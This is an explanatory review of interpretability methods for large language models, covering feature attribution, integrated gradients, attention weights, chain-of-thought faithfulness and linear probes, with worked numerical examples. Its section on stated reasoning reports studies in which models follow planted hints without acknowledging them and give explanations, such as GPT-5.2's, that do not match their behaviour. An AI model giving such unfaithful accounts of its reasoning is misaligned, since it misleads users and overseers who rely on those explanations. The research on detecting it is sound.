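# Explanation methods for large language models, and whether their results reflect the model, correlated information or the method

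## What is being explained, and two ways a result can mislead

Explanation methods for large language models are techniques for finding out why a model gave a particular output, or what information it held while computing that output. A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Developers choose the training procedure, but nobody writes the rules the trained network uses to turn a question into an answer. Those rules are encoded in billions of numerical parameters that no human can read directly.

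Researchers have tried four broad ways around this. They measure which parts of a prompt affect the output of the network under study (the target model), train small classifiers on its internal states, change those states and observe the output, or train a second language model to describe the states in words.

Positive results from such methods sometimes have a different cause from the one the researchers had in mind. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. They found "significant" activity because they had not corrected for the number of statistical tests they ran. The paper collects comparable cases from neural network research, in which standard methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random parameters.

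### From tokens to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation as a stream of vectors that each layer adds to.

A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model has a table containing a vector, or row of numbers, for each token in its vocabulary, and it looks up the vector for each token in the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to the vector at every position twice.

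Attention comes first, and it brings in information from other positions. For the token at position 5, an attention head computes a weight for each of positions 1 to 5, with the weights summing to 1. It transforms the vectors at those positions and adds their weighted sum to the vector at position 5. After that, a feed-forward network works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by another matrix and adds the result. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the whole step in one line:

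h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ. An activation is this vector, for one token at one layer.

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a final matrix, which gives one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 0, the probabilities would be 7.39/8.39 and 1/8.39, or about 88% and 12%. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

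Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, so information from an early layer can still be present at the last one, although a later layer can cancel it. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that an activation may therefore contain information from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

### Directions in activation space

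A vector of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and much of the field works with directions in that space. A direction is a vector v of length 1. Researchers measure how far an activation h extends along v by multiplying the matching entries and adding the products. In two dimensions, if h = (3, 1) and v = (0.8, 0.6), the result is 2.4 + 0.6 = 3.0. They can also change this value by adding a multiple of v to h. Adding 2v raises it to 5.0 and leaves the part of h perpendicular to v unchanged.

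The idea that directions carry meaning predates the transformer. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes the best-known case, Word2Vec, a 2013 system that assigned one vector to each word. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result whose nearest word vector is "queen". The linear representation hypothesis extends this idea to the activations of language models. It holds that a concept corresponds to a direction, and that the activation's value along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples, such as features spread over several interacting subspaces. Single entries of the activation vector are usually harder to match to a concept than directions are, because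 one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

### Decodable, represented, used

A researcher who finds a direction that separates true statements from false ones might then make any of three claims, which are easy to confuse.

The weakest claim is that truth is decodable. A property is decodable if a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, can predict it better than chance. The evidence is the probe's score on examples not used in training, compared with the score from guessing. A better score establishes a statistical dependence. Such dependence is common in nature; tree rings, for example, carry information about a tree's age. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) uses this example to argue that a system can share a great deal of information with something in its environment without having a state that represents it.

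A model uses information if changing that information inside the model would change the output. Probe scores cannot establish this, so researchers need to intervene by deliberately changing an activation or the flow of information between positions. They also need to make a comparable change elsewhere as a control.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, ran such a test on very small transformers, with two layers and one attention head per layer. The models had to continue strings of nested brackets of many types, matching each closing bracket to the most recent unclosed opening bracket. A probe could decode nesting depth, with predictions that had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth, but deleting the depth directions did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention from a closing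 bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random link.

The model plainly uses the matching link. Whether it uses depth is less clear, because the same researchers' further interventions on the inputs to the attention computation indicated that the depth and distance directions help determine where attention goes. A deletion that changes nothing is weak evidence that the model doesn't use what was deleted, since the model may have another way to reach the same answer.

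The gap between decoding and use also appears in a model of ordinary size. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) studied a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. The features most aligned with the probe overlapped by about 12% with those that most affected the model's output. Removing features that appeared in both groups flipped the output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for an equally large set aligned only with the probe and 1% for a random set.

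"Represents" is the hardest of the three words to define. Writers on machine learning often call any internal activation a "representation", which makes it empty to say that a model represents something. Philosophers require more. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property when it carries information about the property, when the system uses that information to perform its task, and when the pattern could in principle be wrong. In her example, a model rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, supposedly because it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation requires an internal state that represents part of speech and has the wrong value here. It would be good evidence for the explanation if researchers found that state, changed its value from verb to noun,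 and the model then accepted the sentence.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops Harding's requirement that error be possible. It also objects to tying representation to a particular task, arguing that this makes explanations less general. Despite this disagreement, a probe score alone bears only on the first of Harding's conditions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats going beyond this as a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made, as when a researcher reports that a concept is linearly decodable and concludes that the network computes it.

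### A probe that finds the word "not"

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 statements, half true and half false. The word "not" appears in 450 of the 500 false statements and 50 of the 500 true ones. The researcher trains a probe to detect false statements from the target model's activations, and the probe classifies 90% of the statements correctly.

A rule that only checks for the word "not" does as well as the probe. It labels statements containing "not" as false and all others as true, and gets 900 of the 1,000 right. The activations may well encode whether "not" occurred, so the probe may be detecting that word rather than anything about truth. A new set of statements, with "not" in half of the true ones and half of the false ones, would distinguish these possibilities. The rule's accuracy would fall to 50%, while a probe that detects falsehood should stay near 90%.

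Information overlap occurs when the property of interest goes together with other information, so that a method can succeed by reading the other information instead. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from grammar. Many words occur almost exclusively as one part of speech, so a probe for grammatical category may be identifying the word and inferring the category from it.

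Researchers disagree about whether truth probes work on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann reported in 2024 that the probes fail to generalise across negation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions whether this holds in general and proposes that success depends more on the target model than on the probe. It tests this by training probes on affirmative statements about a topic and trying them on negated statements about the same facts. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) addresses the problem in its dataset by using varied negations written by language models. Some contain "not" and others simply assert a wrong fact, to make probes less likely to use negation as a shortcut.

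A probe can also score well because it has memorised its training labels. Suppose a researcher flips a coin to label each word in the vocabulary, giving "copper" a 1 and "river" a 0, and trains a second probe to predict the label from the word's activation. The labels are random, so nothing in the target model corresponds to them. If the same words appear in the training and test sets, a sufficiently flexible probe will still do well, because it can identify each word from its activation and has memorised that word's label.

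Hewitt and Liang introduced tests of this form in 2019 and called them control tasks. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that they are needed because a probe can score well by memorising word identities. A probe that can learn random labels could also have learned "noun" and "verb" by memorising words, so a high score on the real labels is not yet evidence about grammar in the model.

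A score is a methodological artefact when it comes from the classifier, the data set, the prompt or the scoring rule rather than the target model. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) writes probe performance as a function of the probe, the data used for the probe, the target model and the data on which that model was trained. A researcher who reports a probe's score as a fact about the target model is assuming that the probe and its data did not influence the score.

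*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports an extreme case. A simple probe predicted the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews with some success, using activations from a version of BERT, an older language model, whose parameters were entirely random. The network had learned nothing about sentiment, but its activations still varied with the input words, and the probe could learn from the labels how those variations related to sentiment.

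### Accuracy, AUROC, entropy and mutual information

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. It depends on the mix of examples. If 900 of 1,000 statements are true, a classifier that always answers "true" scores 90%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, removes that dependence. It is the probability that a randomly chosen false statement gets a higher falsehood score than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The classifier that always answers "true" gets 0.5. The rule that looks for "not" orders 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the pairs correctly and ties on another 0.18, so it gets 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. AUROC therefore protects against a lopsided data set but not against information overlap.

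One also cannot compare scores across properties, because a score measures only how available the information is. Shen and colleagues decoded speaker identity from a speech model with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, both adjusted for unequal class sizes, but this does not mean that speaker identity does more to shape the activations.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits and comes from Claude Shannon's 1948 work. For outcomes with probabilities p, it is the sum of −p log₂ p. Before anyone reads a statement from the balanced set, "true" and "false" each have probability 0.5, so the entropy is 1 bit.

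Mutual information is the average fall in that entropy after one learns something else. In the example, the probability that a statement is false becomes 0.9 if it contains "not" and 0.1 if it does not. The remaining entropy is about 0.47 bits in both cases, so the mutual information between the word and falsehood is about 0.53 bits. It is zero in the set where "not" is spread evenly across true and false statements.

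Belinkov explains that training a probe can be seen as estimating the mutual information between a model's activations and a property. Mutual information is symmetric and does not measure causation. Because the model computes its activations from the text, they cannot carry more information about a property of the text than the text itself does. Mutual information can therefore be high even if the model has only passed its input along.

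### Four approaches and their standards of success

Surveys classify the methods differently. In *Towards Transparent AI*, Palikhe, Yu and colleagues (2025) sort them by the target model's architecture and record whether each method needs access to the model's internals. Barez and colleagues sort them by the kind of evidence they provide. To judge whether a result reflects the target model, it helps to compare what each method takes as input with what its users count as success.

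| Approach | What it reads | What it outputs | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations from the prompt, the output and the model's own account | Prompt and output, sometimes gradients | A score for each part of the prompt, or a written reason | Changing the parts named as important changes the output as expected |
| Probes | Activations, with labels for training | A predicted property | Accuracy or AUROC above a baseline on new examples |
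| Decomposition and intervention | Activations and the connections between components | Features, or a diagram of a mechanism | Changing a component changes the output as predicted, and control changes do not |
| End-to-end explainers | Activations, usually with a question | A statement or answer in words | Answers match the target model's behaviour, or facts known about it, on new cases |

An end-to-end explainer is a system trained as a whole, on a measurable objective, to turn activations into readable statements about the target model. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) built one in *Predictive Concept Decoders*. Its encoder reduces each activation to a short list of active concepts, and a language model, the verbaliser, predicts the following text from that list. Training adjusts both parts together to reduce the prediction error. Earlier automated systems used a general-purpose language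 model to propose and test hypotheses about the activations, but did not train it for that task.

The definition excludes some similar methods, such as Patchscopes (2024), which inserts an activation into a separate prompt and lets an ordinary language model continue the text. The model produces words from the activation but has not been trained to do so. LatentQA meets the definition because it fine-tunes the verbaliser on activations paired with questions and answers.

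## Explanations drawn from the prompt, the output and the model's own account

Explanations based on the prompt and the output have a practical advantage over ones based on activations, because they concern an answer the model gave. If a researcher thinks the word "not" led a model to call a film review negative, she can remove the word and run the model again. A highlighted word or a paragraph of reasons also makes sense to someone who doesn't know what an activation is, which matters when the person asking is a patient or a loan applicant. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) lists legal duties among the reasons for explaining models, citing the "right to explanation" in European data protection law.

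These methods are also the ones people use most. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with experience of explanation tools. Of these, 70.6% had used feature attribution, which scores parts of the input, and 44.1% said that explanations had helped them significantly. The same percentage said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model represents or computes, and 23.5% had either not evaluated it or had assumed it. A user who says an explanation helped but has not checked its faithfulness may be reporting only its plausibility, which is how convincing a person finds it.

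### Deleting tokens

The simplest way to attribute an output to parts of the prompt is to delete a token and measure the change. Take a toy model that scores a review's sentiment from two tokens, "not" and "good". Let x₁ be 1 if "not" is present and 0 if it is absent, let x₂ do the same for "good", and let the score be

F(x₁, x₂) = x₂ − 2x₁x₂

"Good" alone scores 1, "not" alone scores 0, "not good" scores −1, and an empty prompt scores 0. Deleting "not" from "not good" raises the score by 2, so "not" had an effect of −2. Deleting "good" raises it by 1, so "good" had an effect of −1. These effects add up to −3, although the whole phrase scores only 1 below the empty prompt, because deleting the tokens one at a time counts their joint effect twice.

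LIME and SHAP, two popular methods, try many combinations instead. LIME deletes random subsets of the prompt and fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of the tokens, to the resulting outputs. SHAP uses Shapley values, an idea from game theory, adding the tokens one by one, recording how much each changes the score, and averaging over every possible order. "Not" changes the score by 0 if it comes first and by −2 if it follows "good", so it gets −1. "Good" gets the average of 1 and −1, which is 0. Ten tokens already have 3,628,800 orders, so in practice software has to estimate the average. Palikhe and colleagues add that it is unclear what should replace a removed token.

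Deleting part of a prompt can make that part seem more or less important to the model than it is. The output may change only because the deletion leaves text that nobody would write. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that removing a comma can change a language model's answer, and that altered prompts sometimes lead a model to refuse the task. They also cite cases where a model still predicted a review's sentiment after researchers had removed every word that expressed one. The prompt may also contain the same information twice. In a review with both "dreadful" and "awful", deleting either word may change nothing, even if the model relies on both.

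Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that deletion tests are unreliable for large language models, but they accept that an unchanged answer can be evidence against an explanation in which the deleted words caused that answer. Deleting an irrelevant word of similar length provides a control. If that changes the output just as much, the original change is an artefact of the deletion.

### Integrated gradients

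A gradient measures how fast the output changes as one input number changes slightly. Computing it doesn't require deleting any of the input, but it can be 0 for an input that matters. Suppose a function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 its gradient is 0, although x is the only reason the output isn't 0.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this by adding up gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′, which stands for the absence of input, to the actual input x. For input number i, the integrated gradient is

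IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

For "not good" with an empty baseline, both inputs equal α at each point on the line. The gradient for "not" is −2x₂ = −2α, which averages −1 as α goes from 0 to 1. The gradient for "good" is 1 − 2x₁ = 1 − 2α, which averages 0. So "not" gets −1 and "good" gets 0, and these sum to −1, the difference in score between "not good" and the empty prompt. The values sum to this difference for any differentiable model, a property called completeness. In a real language model each token is a vector, so the calculation gives a value for every entry of the vector, and researchers usually add these up to get one value per token.

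SHAP gives the same answer as integrated gradients here, but the two methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function min(x₁, x₂) with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, because only that input limits the output, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues describe the choice as somewhat subjective.

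The baseline matters just as much. If the toy model's baseline is the word "good" instead of an empty prompt, "not" gets −2 rather than −1, even though the model hasn't changed. Both scores are correct for their own baselines, but a researcher who reports one without its baseline presents a choice of method as a fact about the model. For text, the 2017 paper suggests a vector of zeros, which normally matches no token in the vocabulary.

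Sundararajan and colleagues derived integrated gradients from axioms because every empirical test they considered failed to separate errors caused by the altered input, the model and the attribution method. One axiom requires that two networks with identical outputs for every input get identical attributions. This makes sense if the goal is to assign credit for an output, but it also means that integrated gradients cannot distinguish two networks that reach the same outputs by different internal steps. Barez and colleagues say that attribution in general has the same limit, since it can indicate which inputs matter but not how the model processes them.

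### Different models, same attribution

Attributions can also fail to predict what the model would do if the input changed. Consider two models with one input, f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x². Both output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, so any method that satisfies completeness gives x an attribution of 1 in both cases. If x rises to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 but g falls to 0.88, so a user who reads the attribution as "more x means a higher score" would be wrong about g.

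*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a general result of this kind for methods that are both complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are. For moderately rich classes of models, there is no guarantee that someone using these methods will do better than random guessing at inferring how the model would behave on changed inputs, or at finding spurious features, which are inputs the model should not rely on. The theorem allows an exception under strong assumptions about the training algorithm or the data. A defender of these methods can therefore reply that real models are better behaved than the worst case, but that assumption needs to be tested for each model.

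*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) finds a different limit, caused by overlapping information. Suppose "dreadful" and "awful" almost always occur together in the training data. One training run may produce a model that relies on "dreadful", and another may produce an equally accurate model that relies on "awful". A ranking of words must then either change between the models, which makes it unstable, or be unfaithful to one of them. The only alternative is to leave the two words unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete. The proof is four lines long and has been verified in the proof assistant Lean. The result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to say which word marks a bad review in general, but it does not prevent a correct description of one trained model.

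### Attributions from networks with random weights

Researchers display attributions for image classifiers as saliency maps, in which the brightest pixels have the highest scores. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the new maps with the originals. In another test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images.

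Maps made from plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that sets negative gradients to zero as it works back through the network, gave almost the same map no matter how many layers were random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that uses no trained model.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird in a photograph remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The ranking of pixels by the size of their scores also stayed similar, but when the ranking included the sign of the scores, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline remains because the method multiplies the averaged gradient by xᵢ − xᵢ′, so a black pixel scores zero against a black baseline whatever the network computes. The outline is therefore an artefact of the method that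 comes from the image and the choice of baseline. In a language model, the corresponding factor is the token's vector minus the baseline vector, so a token with a large vector could get a large score even from an untrained network.

Later work narrowed these findings. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that left the gradients unmodified responded to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected to the test itself. On images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. The original failures occurred partly because edges and evidence overlap in images of a single object. In a photograph of a bird, for example, both are in the same place, so a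 map that traces edges is hard to tell from one that tracks the evidence for "bird".

### Attention weights as explanations

A model already computes attention weights, so using them as an explanation takes almost no extra computation. Programs such as BertViz draw the weights as lines between tokens. Palikhe and colleagues report that people use these visualizations to look for bias and to find important attention heads, but warn that relying on attention alone can mislead.

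A position with a high attention weight can still contribute little to a head's output, because the head multiplies each position's weight by a vector computed from that position, called the value, before adding the results. Suppose a head gives a comma a weight of 0.9 and "not" a weight of 0.1, but the comma's value vector has length 0.1 and that of "not" has length 5. The comma then contributes a vector of length 0.09 and "not" one of length 0.5. In later layers, the vector at the comma's position may also contain information from the whole clause before it, so a high weight on the comma may have little to do with punctuation.

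In 2019, Jain and Wallace objected in *Attention is not Explanation* that very different attention weights can lead to nearly the same prediction, so the weights a model used cannot explain that prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the existence of other workable weights does not make the actual ones irrelevant. They disagree partly about whether an explanation has to be the only one possible. Changing the attention, as Sharma and colleagues did in their bracket experiment, gives more direct evidence than looking at it.

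### The model's stated reasoning

Chat models can also give reasons in words. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in a written chain of thought before answering. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that models produce such text by inspecting their own workings. A model generates it by the same process as any other text, with no separate record of how it reached the answer, and asking for an explanation can change the answer.

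In the usual test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint towards a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that a 2025 Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues found such mentions in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Young applied the same kinds of hint to 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and another that the model had picked it in an earlier conversation. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the models acknowledged the hint, which they did in 69.7% of these cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier result. Young attributes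 the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

The scoring rule also has a large effect on the results, so percentages from such studies reflect both the model and the judge. A classifier that searched for key phrases, and sent only unclear cases to a panel of language models, put the overall rate of acknowledging hints at 82.6%. For the professor hint it gave 97.3%, compared with 53.9% when Claude was the judge. This hint had the highest rate of any text hint under the classifier but one of the lowest under Claude. The phrase search accepted any mention of the professor, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

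Users who see only the final answer are much less likely to see the hint mentioned. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned it, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) defend stated reasoning on different grounds. They argue that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short text can list everything that influenced a computation spread across many layers. They first reproduced the pessimistic result on three small models, where the hint test classed at least 80% of the reasoning as unfaithful. They then sampled 128 answers per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k samples would mention the hint. For the professor hint and Google's Gemma-3-4B, that chance was close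 to 90% at k = 16.

That rise is weak evidence. If 10% of a model's samples mention the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%, but a user who reads one answer will usually not see a mention. For two less conspicuous hints, extra samples made little difference in the small models.

Zaman and Srivastava's mediation analysis is stronger. To measure the hint's direct effect, they added it to the prompt but kept the reasoning written without it. To measure the indirect effect, they removed the hint but inserted the reasoning written under its influence. With the professor hint, this reasoning raised the probability of the hinted option in every combination of small model and task, even though it never mentioned the hint. The reasoning therefore influenced the answer. It could still mislead, because an invented argument for option B can push a model towards B while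 concealing why the model wrote it. Zaman and Srivastava also report that their automated judge had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31% in detecting mentions of a hint. Their main comparisons held when they kept only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words.

### Predicting behaviour from self-explanations

Work from 2026 asks a more practical question: does an explanation help someone predict what the model will do next? Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Most came from real data sets on subjects such as heart disease and income, which avoids the unnatural text that deletion produces. Other language models saw a model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, with and without its explanation. The score is the share of possible improvement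 that the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 30%, because accuracy rose by 9 of the 30 points it could have risen. The 18 models scored between 11% and 36.5%, so every model's explanations helped the predictors on average. Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and gave a preference for inaction as the reason. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

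*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that self-explanations also improved predictions by human participants. The size of the improvement depended on how the researchers constructed the second question and on who made the prediction, so it is not a fixed property of a model either.

An explanation can be helpful without containing anything specific to the model that wrote it. Any sensible account of why a patient might have heart disease could help, because models tend to weigh the same symptoms. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3, so most of the benefit didn't depend on the explanation coming from the same family.

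The remaining difference, 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points across five model families, is their evidence that self-explanations contain privileged information, meaning information about a model that its inputs and outputs do not already reveal. But the outside models only had to agree with the target model on a single answer. An outside model that had seen hundreds of the target's earlier answers might close the gap without access to the target's internal states.

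## Reading properties from activations with probes

Attributions and self-explanations describe a model from the outside, whereas a probe works on its activations. The model computes those activations from the prompt, so any fact about the text that a probe finds in them was already in the text. It isn't obvious what anyone learns about the model by finding that fact in its activations.

A network's later layers cannot add information about the input, but they can put what is there into a form that is easier to use. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) illustrates this with a picture of a lion, printed once as a photograph and once as the raw digits of a computer file. The digits hold more information, but a person could recognize the lion quickly only from the photograph. A linear probe can only weight and add the entries of an activation,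 so its score measures how easy the information is to use.

Alain and Bengio tested this on ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. A linear probe trained on the raw pixels misclassified 99% of the photographs. The error rate was 94% after the first block of layers, 77% after the eighth and 31% after the sixteenth and last, and it fell at almost every block in between. They compared probes to thermometers, because a probe takes a reading without affecting the network. In another experiment, they built a 128-layer network with a shortcut past the first half. The network trained successfully, but probes showed that no useful signal passed through the layers the shortcut bypassed.

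### Fitting a probe

A researcher first chooses a property and collects text labelled for it. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied truth, using simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". The researcher then runs each text through the target model and records the activation at a chosen layer and token. Marks and Tegmark chose the full stop at the end of the statement and, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, layer 15. When they used the last word instead, the activations sometimes grouped by that word, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

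The usual probe is a logistic regression. It turns an activation h into a probability that the statement is true:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a single number. If h = (3, 1), w = (0.8, 0.6) and b = −2, then w·h + b = 1 and p is about 0.73. Training adjusts w and b but not the target model. The penalty for each example is −ln p if the statement is true and −ln(1 − p) if it is false, so the penalty here is 0.31 or 1.31, respectively. The average penalty has no local minimum worse than the global one, so training can't get stuck in one. Alain and Bengio gave this as an advantage of keeping probes linear.

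The researcher must then test the probe on statements left out of training, because with 1,000 statements and 4,096 entries in each activation, a linear probe can usually fit any labelling of its training set perfectly. A harder test uses statements on a different subject. Repeating the procedure at every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), the curve for truth peaked in the middle layers for every model and data set. Linear probes also beat small neural networks in that study, although the networks are more flexible.

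### The difference of means

Logistic regression looks for the direction that best separates two classes, which may differ from the direction along which the model stores the property. A simpler method subtracts the average activation of the false statements from the average activation of the true ones:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

Marks and Tegmark explain why the two methods can disagree even when no other feature in the data is correlated with truth. Suppose a model has activations with two entries and stores truth by adding t × (1, 0), where t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. It also stores the statement's length by adding f × (0.6, 0.8), where f ranges evenly from −3 to 3 in both classes. The length terms average to zero in each class, so the difference of means is (2, 0), which points along the truth direction. But using this direction as a classifier produces errors. A false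 statement with f = 3 scores −1 + 1.8 = 0.8 along (1, 0), so it is classified as true.

Logistic regression, if trained for long enough, converges to the direction (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to the length direction. Every true statement then scores 0.8 and every false one −0.8, whatever its length. In this example, this direction classifies statements better than the difference of means but is a worse estimate of where the model stores truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* similarly distinguishes probes designed to find a geometric structure from probes trained only to maximise the probability of the labels.

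Marks and Tegmark found a gap of this kind in LLaMA-2-13B. They trained a logistic regression probe and a difference-of-means probe on statements about cities, then added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish vocabulary. A score of 0 means that this did not change how the model labelled the false statements, and 1 means that the model labelled them true as confidently as it did true statements. Logistic regression scored 0.13 and the difference of means 0.77, although the two probes classified the vocabulary statements about equally well. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the scores were close, at 0.55 and 0.58.

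### What early studies found

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, set ten probing tasks for encoders, networks that turn a sentence into one vector. The tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences, included counting the words in a sentence, naming the tense of its main verb and detecting whether one word had been swapped for another. For tense, no main verb appeared in both the training and test sets, so a probe could not succeed by memorising verbs. Conneau and colleagues concluded that encoders capture a wide range of linguistic properties, well beyond what simple baselines can reach.

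Some of their results cast some doubt on that conclusion. A probe identified the main verb's tense with 89.5% accuracy from an encoder trained to translate English into French, but it reached 89.2% with an untrained encoder of the same design and 89.1% with a plain average of the word vectors. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence, so a probe could do well by reading the majority tense without locating the main verb. Training did help on other tasks, such as identifying a sentence's top-level phrases, where accuracy rose from 71.8% to 81.9%.

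The results also contained an artefact, because one encoder had learned to reproduce the output of the same automatic parser that supplied the labels for several tasks. A manual check had found that only 88% of the labels marking the subject as singular or plural were correct, but a probe on this encoder agreed with 95.1% of them because the encoder had learned the parser's mistakes.

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, went after a whole structure instead of a label. A parse tree connects each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", one link joins "chef" to "was", because it is the chef who has run out. "Store" stands next to "was" but is four links away from it, by a path that runs through "chef". Hewitt and Manning looked for a matrix B that makes the squared distance between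 two transformed activations equal to the number of links between the words:

d(i, j)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

Training chooses the B that minimises the absolute difference between d(i, j)² and the number of links, averaged over the pairs of words in each sentence. A perfect B might put "chef" at (0, 0), "was" at (1, 0) and "store" at (0, 1.73). The squared distances are then 1 from "chef" to "was", 3 from "chef" to "store" and 4 from "was" to "store", which match the numbers of links in the tree. Squared distances can match the tree because, by Pythagoras' theorem, they add up along perpendicular directions, just as links add up along a path.

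A program recovers a tree from the distances by joining all the words with the set of links that has the shortest total length. A second probe predicts each word's depth in the tree, which shows which of two linked words depends on the other. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out that the distances do not show the type of grammatical relation between linked words.

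Hewitt and Manning found suitable matrices for BERT and for ELMo, another early language model, but not for baselines such as word vectors that ignore context. They took this as evidence that whole syntax trees are implicit in the geometry of the models' activations. A blog post about the work, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, says more cautiously that a probe answers a "proxy question" about whether the model encodes syntax in a form that this particular probe can extract.

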